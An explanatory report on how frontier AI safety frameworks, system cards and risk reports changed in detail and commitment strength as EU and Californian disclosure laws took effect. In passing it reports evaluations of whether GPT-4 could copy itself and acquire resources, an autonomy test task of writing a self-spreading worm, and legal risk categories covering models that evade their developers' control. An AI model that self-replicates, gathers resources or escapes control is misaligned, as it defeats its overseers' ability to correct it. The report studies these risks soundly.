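# How the detail of frontier AI safety documents changed as disclosure laws took effect, 2023 to 2026

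## The documents and what counts as detail

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, publish documents about the severe harm those models could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They started doing this voluntarily in 2023. The law has required parts of this disclosure in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. The European rules apply to companies largely through the EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's rules are in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53.

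Laws like these can make safety documents more detailed or less. A duty to disclose should add detail, because a company that once wrote nothing on a subject now has to write something. But under SB 53 a company can also be penalized for what it writes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noted in endorsing the bill that developers would answer publicly for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". A penalty for false statements or broken commitments should make a company careful, and the easiest way to be careful is to write sentences that nobody can show to be false. A company could instead check its facts harder, or promise only what it already does. Which effect was stronger depends a good deal on the document and on what one counts as detail.

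### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

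These texts describe what companies plan to do. Most consist of if-then promises to add stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. Nine of the twelve companies also set conditions for holding back deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. A pause commitment is a promise to stop when the required safeguards are not ready. Companies write their frameworks for the public and policymakers, and partly for their own staff, since a public goal can force work that would otherwise be delayed. A company can also revise its framework at any time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

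A compliance framework covers much of the same material but is written for regulators. Anthropic published one shortly before SB 53 took effect, explaining that it would serve the new law while the Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both the Californian and the European rules, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described it as applying parts of the older Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. Safety and security chiefs may propose changes to it, but OpenAI's legal department oversees the updates. Microsoft's voluntary safety framework has the same name, so a document's title doesn't reliably show which kind it is.

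Voluntary and legal texts can differ even on basic terms, and the legal text is more exact about what counts as severe or catastrophic harm. OpenAI's compliance framework includes among severe harms a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory thresholds to the company's compliance documents.

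A system card, which some companies call a model card, is released alongside a model. In it, the developer tells customers and outside researchers what its tests found and which safeguards it put in place. The law has also created a counterpart to the system card. OpenAI now records its assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report (a "transparency report" under SB 53) and publishes details in a system card or other reporting at launch.

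The risk report is the newest type of document. Anthropic issued its first under the current policy in February 2026 and publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes beyond a system card by weighing the safeguards along with the model's abilities, covering the whole company (including models that only staff use), and ending each category of risk with an overall rating. In-house experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve it. Anthropic then publishes a redacted version, while at least 200 employees see the full text.

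A risk report mostly covers past results, but its descriptions of safeguards also carry a limited promise about the future. Anthropic undertakes either to keep to those descriptions or to report noteworthy changes, which is a much weaker commitment than "we will not deploy unless".

### Six meanings of "detail"

"Detail" can mean at least six things, so a reader who says these documents have become vague and one who calls them thorough may both be right.

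Length is the crudest measure of detail, because a long document can be mostly repetition. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found almost all of it meaningfully new.

Coverage is the number of relevant topics that appear at all. METR measures it by tallying which companies address which elements. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) measures it in a survey of 100 model cards, where technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards and safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. In both tallies, a thin paragraph counts as much as a thorough one.

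Specificity is the extent to which a statement gives numbers, actors, dates or conditions that an outsider could check. The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, contains both vague and specific passages. In one passage that METR reproduces, the company will act when a model "could facilitate biological security threats". In another, the company specifies who it is concerned about, someone with only introductory biology experience. Numbers help, but a statement that includes them can still be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of capability gains or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic (2026) rewrote it to mean the pace of capability gains.

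Commitment strength is how firmly a statement binds the company, from "will" down to "may consider", and it is separate from specificity. xAI's framework is among the few that rely on quantitative benchmarks, but it introduces them as thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so it is highly specific but commits the company to little. Discretionary language, such as "may" or "as appropriate", leaves the action to the company's judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found such language in most frameworks' pause commitments. The study acknowledges that this flexibility may be sensible while nobody is sure which safeguards work. However, it also leaves outsiders able to verify less.

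Whether readers can verify a claim depends on what they can access as well as how the claim is worded. A company can state precisely what happened on its internal servers and still leave readers with nothing to check. One usable test comes from Anthropic's policy, which treats a risk report as significantly redacted when someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Even a fuller text may not justify its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of part of the February risk report, concludes that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of model use that provided little evidence about overall risk.

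The last aspect of detail is timeliness, or when the detail arrives relative to the decision it concerns. Test results published three months after a model's release come too late to inform a customer who chose the model on release day. Frameworks have a similar problem when a company leaves its safeguards undefined until the dangerous capability appears, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls deferred specification.

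The six can change independently, so a rewrite can improve a text on one and worsen it on another. For example, the invented promise "We will test every new model for biological risk before release" is short, firm and vague. The table gives four ways a company might rewrite it.

| Invented rewrite | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "We will test every model for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks throughout its life, drawing on internal research and industry practice." | Length, coverage | Specificity: the deadline "before release" has gone |
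| "Before release we may run a trial with 40 novices, and may delay the model if they complete 25% more laboratory steps than a control group." | Specificity | Commitment strength |
| "We will not release a model that helps novices complete 25% more laboratory steps than a control group in our internal trial." | Specificity, commitment strength | Coverage: help to experts no longer counts |
| "Two months after release, an outside laboratory tested the model on 40 novices. We attach its full results." | Specificity, verifiability | Timeliness, and any promise about the next model |

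In 2026 Anthropic replaced a short threshold for novel biological weapons with a longer one. A model met the old threshold if it could "significantly help" an attacker, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz accepted the new threshold's scenario as a reasonable main one but worried about the routes to a weapon that it leaves out. Counting specific terms would make the change look like an improvement, but checking which models now trigger the threshold probably would not.

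### Three hypotheses

If the laws made companies more cautious and detail fell, successive versions of a company's framework from about August 2025 should contain fewer numbers, named roles and deadlines, and more "may" and "as appropriate", with no matching gain in its other documents. Specific, firm statements should go first, because a regulator can most easily prove a breach of those, while length and coverage hold steady or grow. Numbers can cause trouble for a company even without a law. In the October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ran out. The new version of the policy allowed six months. To count as evidence of the laws' effect, later softening therefore has to exceed, or differ in kind from, the softening that came before.

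The opposite hypothesis is that detail rose. If so, companies with less detailed frameworks should catch up with the others, and the new material should mostly cover subjects that the EU code or SB 53 lists. Researchers can sort that material with the help of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that marks which passages derive from the EU code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. More headings would be weak support, because a company can put a paragraph of generalities under each. For the hypothesis to hold, the documents must become more specific without their commitments becoming weaker.

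Detail may also have shifted between documents and between kinds of statement. In that case, voluntary frameworks would have lost firm, specific promises while system cards and risk reports gained specific results, and compliance frameworks would describe current processes in general terms. This third hypothesis is the easiest to confirm by accident, because some document is nearly always getting longer. A fair test has to compare statements on the same subject. If a company deletes a numerical threshold for biological risk, forty new pages on cyberattack tests do not replace it. The test also has to record what kind of statement replaced the old one, because a published result describes the last model without committing the company to anything for the next.

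Some detail may have moved into documents the public cannot read. For EU purposes, OpenAI describes its compliance framework as the publicly available summary of its Safety and Security Framework. If a company moved detail from a public policy into a fuller text for regulators, outside readers could not tell this from a real loss of detail.

### Published text and actual practice

All three hypotheses concern what companies disclose. The documents are much weaker evidence of what companies do, which they can overstate or understate. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements in some respects, so a reader who had only its compliance framework would underestimate them.

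Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a well-documented case of the more worrying direction. It listed real-time classifiers, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, among its protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's disclosure that August that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its rating of the risk as of February from very low to low. The February report was long and specific, but it was wrong on this point because Anthropic had not considered those platforms at all when writing it. Outsiders learned of the error only because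 the company published it.

A document with weaker commitments can be a more accurate account of what a company will do. When Anthropic loosened several of its promises in 2026, the research organisation GovAI argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, though it feared that rivals would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether the company would have kept a promise it dropped.

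Few outside checks show whether developers do what their safety documents say. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes safety frameworks as accounts of what developers intend to do. It cites evidence that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

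## Voluntary frameworks and system cards, 2023 to 2024

Before disclosure laws took effect, companies set their own starting point for safety documents. Between March 2023 and October 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the documents that set the pattern for later ones. No regulator could fine the companies for what they wrote, but they still hedged, and by the end of the period Anthropic had removed several numbers from its framework.

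### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023 with a system card attached. The main report gives scores on many tests, from the bar exam to sommelier theory, but omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

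This was a change of policy, since OpenAI had published the size of GPT-3 in 2020. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that the reasons for withholding more were "self evident". Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying of the earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." Neither of the reasons he and the report gave concerned legal liability, so a company that drops technical detail after 2025 may be doing so for the same reasons OpenAI did in 2023.

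The GPT-4 system card disclosed far more. In it, OpenAI described what more than 50 experts found when they tried to make the model misbehave in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. On weapons, GPT-4 sometimes saved testers several hours of research compared with a search engine, but its answers were often too vague to use, and it was more likely to make errors when they asked for multi-step instructions. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and found that it could not. OpenAI cautioned readers against relying on that result because the center had not been able to fine-tune the model and had not tested the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills.

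OpenAI even published evidence against the timing of its launch. It had recruited forecasters to estimate how the launch would affect racing between AI developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and launched without the further delay.

OpenAI named no capability threshold in the GPT-4 system card, so readers could not tell which result, if any, would have stopped the release. The company described its decision as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. Some of the figures were also hard to check. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but this figure came from internal evaluations that outsiders could not rerun.

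### The first frameworks

Anthropic (2023) wrote down such rules six months later in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2 and defined ASL-3 as the next level.

Parts of this first version are more exact than almost anything in the later frameworks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 for autonomy if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One of the five sample tasks was to write a worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and Anthropic would spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt. The company would test its models every three months and after every fourfold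 increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in technique. The tests were meant to trigger early enough to leave a sixfold safety buffer.

Anthropic also made a firm commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the relevant level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. The board had to approve any change to the policy, and a Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board each quarter.

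Other parts were much less specific. The threshold for misuse was a model that would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, with no number attached, and Anthropic was still developing the tests for it. The five autonomy tasks were placeholders. Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before first training an ASL-3 model. It also said it would fix a dangerous vulnerability promptly, for instance within half the time in which a catastrophe "could realistically occur". That number was nearly useless, because nobody outside the company, and probably nobody inside it, could say how long that time was.

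A number that outsiders can check may still measure the wrong thing. *Responsible Scaling*, a review by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared the policy with a British government list of 27 recommended practices. It objected that passing half the autonomy tasks is hard to translate into risk to society, and suggested absolute limits instead, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of an AI-caused biological catastrophe. Such a limit would relate more directly to what the public cares about, but outsiders could not confirm so small a probability as they can count passed tasks.

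OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, followed in December 2023. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and scored each risk from low to critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would keep developing it only if it scored "high" or below. The company would run its tests whenever effective compute doubled. It also set up a Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) describes as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigations.

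The rule was clear about what followed from a score, but OpenAI used its own judgement to assign the scores. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the text "very vague" in several places, although it exceeded his expectations and he was glad it existed. METR records that OpenAI publicly rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models "medium" because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model, and outsiders had no independent way to tell whether the rating should have been one step higher. OpenAI still linked to the December 2023 beta text when it reported on its voluntary commitments in February 2025.

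Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It set Critical Capability Levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also gave a target date, which was rarer, and hoped to have the framework fully in place by early 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2024). But it called the framework "exploratory" and described the risks as beyond the reach of existing models.

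The wording of Google DeepMind's framework was weaker than Anthropic's throughout. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the document often uses "aim" and never uses "commit". More seriously, it noted that Google DeepMind described five levels of security measures and four levels of deployment measures without linking them to test results, so reaching a Critical Capability Level did not oblige the company to do anything in particular. The framework was fairly specific about testing, and the critic thought those details were reasonable.

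### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, four days after Google DeepMind's announcement. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, G42, Naver of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. Four more companies joined later.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to be public about how they implemented these commitments, except where each company judged that disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to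 a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

The commitments gave companies a deadline and a list of what their frameworks had to contain, but they did not specify how precise a threshold had to be and carried no penalties. Ten months after the deadline, METR counted only twelve frameworks, compared with twenty signatories. A company that never published a framework risked some criticism, and one that published a page of generalities probably risked less.

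### Anthropic's rewrite of October 2024

Anthropic replaced its policy after a year of trying to follow it. Some statements became more exact and others lost their numbers.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements |
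| Safety buffer | Sixfold | No figure |
| Effort to draw out a model's abilities | Techniques costing up to 1% of training | Whatever a realistic attacker could use |
| Autonomy | Passing half the set tasks triggers stronger safeguards | Doing a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks triggers further testing |
| AI research | No threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher, or a roughly 1,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year |
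| Biological and similar weapons | "Substantially" more risk than from search engines and textbooks | Significant help to people with basic science training, compared with online resources of 2023 |
| Checks on compliance | Quarterly staff report to the board | Third-party review about once a year |

Anthropic's new threshold for AI research is a precise figure based partly on guesswork. The company estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power behind frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms multiplied this by 2.8, and that improvements after training multiplied it by another 3, though this last factor was an informal estimate. Together these give growth of about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress in one year would mean growth of 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

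Anthropic described its new requirements for tests and safeguards as "less prescriptive". It explained that specific methods went out of date and that the three-month interval had led teams to test often when they should have tested thoroughly. Anthropic had also missed some of its own numerical requirements. Besides the late round of tests, it disclosed that its evaluations in one domain were never designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, and the new version dropped the figure.

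Nearly a year before the EU's duties began, Anthropic was already moving some detail from firm public promises into non-binding descriptions and private documents. Version 1.0 had committed the company to particular ASL-3 safeguards, such as keeping records of model inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Version 2.0 set the standard that the safeguards had to meet but did not specify how to meet it. On the same day, Anthropic published a long description of its planned safeguards on its website, including the use of fake model weights as bait for intruders, and labelled it "non-binding". It also kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would require stronger protection, but considered the list sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

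Anthropic kept the pause commitment but added a step before it. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that offered the same level of assurance. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures failed, and it expected to do so rarely. It would still pause training equally or more capable models until the security standard was in place.

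The competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards or judge its risk by reference to what rivals do, changed more. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for this only in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The company would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. In ordinary times, under a footnote meant to avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic would not include other companies' language models in the baseline when it measured the risk from its own.

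In version 2.0, any other frontier developer, rather than a rogue state, could trigger the exception. If one passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk, which is close to the argument it had rejected in the 2023 footnote. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult a government before lowering the safeguards.

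The clause had also moved from the main text into a footnote, and Anthropic's changelog, which lists the changes the company considered most notable, does not mention it. GovAI later called it an "escape clause" that made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. That reading is fair, though many readers at the time took the pause commitment to be unconditional. Counting firm verbs would have led to the same mistake, because the body of the policy still used "will" while a "might" in footnote 18 qualified all of those sentences.

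### Regulation on the horizon

These documents came out while governments were writing rules. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports on significant new models. An executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the federal government, though not to the public. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the member states gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The Act entered into force that August, and its duties for general-purpose models were due to apply a year later.

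California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety and security protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy, and it would have allowed the state attorney general to sue over violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size regardless of how risky their uses were. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect sixteen days later.

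The companies had governments in mind. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its commitments followed the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US, and in 2024 it hoped its policy might inform regulators about best practices. Google DeepMind said it was following "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term for this kind of policy. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), OpenAI's head of preparedness told a US Senate forum about the company's approach to catastrophic risk, twelve days before OpenAI released its beta framework.

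Companies may have published frameworks in 2023 and 2024 partly to satisfy governments or to shape the coming rules. If so, some of the detail in those documents is already an effect of regulation, and comparing them with documents from 2026 will understate how much detail regulation added.

There is little sign that fear of future penalties made the early texts vaguer. Anthropic published the promises that left it most exposed, with their three-month deadlines and sixfold buffers, while the EU was in the final months of negotiating the AI Act. Its 2024 rewrite removed several of them, but a revision of that size, which needed board approval, had probably been under way well before the veto, and the problems Anthropic described were practical. Version 2.0 is therefore a better starting point than version 1.0 for judging how the laws affected Anthropic's framework, because a comparison starting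 in 2023 would wrongly attribute these earlier removals to the laws.

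## What the EU and US state laws require and penalise

New York and Illinois have followed the EU and California with their own disclosure laws, which start to take effect in 2027. All four regimes require the largest developers to write a safety framework and to report on new models. They differ in who may read these documents and in what happens to a company that doesn't follow its framework.

### The legal calendar

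| Regime | Adoption | Duties apply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | August 2025, for signatories | August 2026, through the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025, amendments signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
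| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Same dates as the duties |

*Article 113, EU AI Act* applied the duties for model providers from August 2025 but delayed the article on fines by a year, so companies wrote their first European documents before the Commission could fine them. California had no similar delay. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and the attorney general could sue from January 2026.

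New York took longer to finalise its law. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025, and the following March Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that she had negotiated, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul had objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it close to California's law.

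The Illinois act takes effect in 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't start until 2028. The act sets no later date for its model reports or its ban on false statements, so both start in 2027.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act six days before enforcement began but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment neither suspends nor defers the duties for those models. The extra time is mostly for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category under the Act. One change affects the large developers. According to a European Parliament summary, the EU's AI Office will have exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when companies in the same corporate group make both. Previously, this applied only when a single company made both.

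### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The EU's safety duties generally cover a company that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and offers it in the EU. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. The US state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher.

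METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the Commission's guidance for such companies. Under that guidance, they might compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and they may face more requests for information because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A company that stays out of the Code could therefore end up giving the regulator more information without publishing any more.

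Signatories write a framework describing how they will assess and mitigate systemic risks, how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and who in the company is responsible for what. The Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory also submits a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must describe the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation, the risk analysis, the safeguards, and any work by outside evaluators. It must also justify why the company considers the risks acceptable.

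Both documents go to the AI Office. According to METR, the public gets summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk". The published summary of a model report may also contain redactions.

A company's full framework might set a numerical threshold for biological risk, describe the test and name the executive who decides, while its public summary says only that the company has such thresholds and reviews them at a senior level. The company would have complied if that summary were enough for the purpose the Code states. Full frameworks in Europe can therefore become more detailed while the public text becomes less detailed.

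The Commission can check the private version by requesting documents and obtaining access to a model for its own evaluations, and it can order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request can by itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

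*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for investigations and fines. The European Commission may ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that a provider's employees have, and may require the provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's evaluators. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. But the regulation protects business secrets in the case file, so even an investigation might reveal little of what a company's full framework contained.

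### What the state laws make public

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Californian statute, and the New York and Illinois laws follow most of its wording. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

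The state laws cover fewer risks than the EU Code. All three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form don't count. Manipulation isn't on the list, so a company can comply without writing about persuasion, which was one of the four risks in OpenAI's 2023 framework.

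Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects:

- national, international and industry standards
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how the company assesses them
- safeguards
- review of the assessments and safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use
- use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
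- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights
- critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

This list ensures that companies address each topic, but little else. Thresholds don't have to be numerical. A company must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the act doesn't require it to hire an assessor, and it could presumably say that it rarely does.

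The company must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but it must publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days.

Developers must publish the model report, which SB 53 calls a transparency report, no later than they release the model. Smaller frontier developers need only include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

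The deadline makes disclosure more timely. But the act requires only summaries, so a company that used to publish full results could now publish less and still comply.

The redaction rules are the same in all three states. A company may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe "the character and justification" of the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. No official has to approve a redaction first. A company may rarely need to redact a framework, because it can write in general terms from the start, with no visible omission for readers to question.

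California, like the EU, requires developers to give the government some information that the public can't read. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the reports on critical safety incidents that developers must file within 15 days. From January 2027, the office will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents.

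### What SB 53 penalizes

The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, though smaller ones must also publish basic model reports and avoid false statements. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document", makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The last provision makes the commitments in a company's framework legally binding, even if the act does not otherwise require them.

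Only the attorney general can sue under the act. The penalty depends on severity and may not exceed $1 million "per violation". The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that skipped a promised test on four models might have committed one violation or four.

According to a California State Assembly summary of the amendments, legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for false statements made in good faith. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. New York and Illinois also set a $1 million limit for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for each later one.

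The act bans all frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such a statement about their "implementation of, or compliance with" their frameworks. The wording isn't limited to the documents the act requires, so the ban seems to cover blog posts and interviews too.

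The exception protects a statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless claim wouldn't be protected.

This exception applies only to statements, and the act has no equivalent for a company that breaks a promise in its framework. A company that missed a testing deadline because its equipment failed, or because its researchers had concluded that the test was useless, would still be in violation as the act is worded, though the violation might be less severe.

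Under SB 53, a company thus faces less legal risk from an honest mistake about a past test than from an honest failure to run a promised one. Its lawyers have good reason to worry less about detail in system cards, which report results, than in frameworks, which make promises. This would help to explain a shift of detail from frameworks to system cards.

### Drafting a promise to test

The table compares three options for a company writing its SB 53 framework. The company could include the sentence "we will test every six months", include a hedged version, or leave the subject out.

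| Wording | If a test is three days late | If the company runs no tests for two years |
|---|---|---|
| "We will test every six months." | A violation, probably minor | A clear and more serious violation |
| "We aim to test regularly, as appropriate." | No violation | Arguable |
| Nothing about testing | No promise to break | No promise to break |

Anthropic faced no legal penalty for the late round of evaluations it disclosed in 2024, but a large developer that made the same mistake under a published SB 53 framework could be sued. If the developer then claimed in its next system card that it had followed the framework, that statement could be a second violation, though the good-faith exception might excuse it if the developer had reasonably believed it was true.

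Hedged wording removes most of this exposure, but not all of it. "We aim to test" is still a statement about how the company manages risk, and it would be false if the company had no such aim.

The act requires a framework to address all ten subjects, so a company cannot stay silent on any of them, even though silence looks safest in the table. For example, a framework must describe how the company assesses capabilities against its thresholds. One that left out testing would probably not comply, and the company would be liable for publishing it even if it tested its models every week. The framework can omit how often the company tests, because the act does not require that detail.

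A cautious lawyer would therefore mention all ten subjects but avoid intervals, figures and named people. If many frameworks were written this way, coverage would rise and specificity would fall. A company can also reduce its risk by promising a test every twelve months while continuing to run one every six. The commitment stays specific and firm, but the public can hold the company to less.

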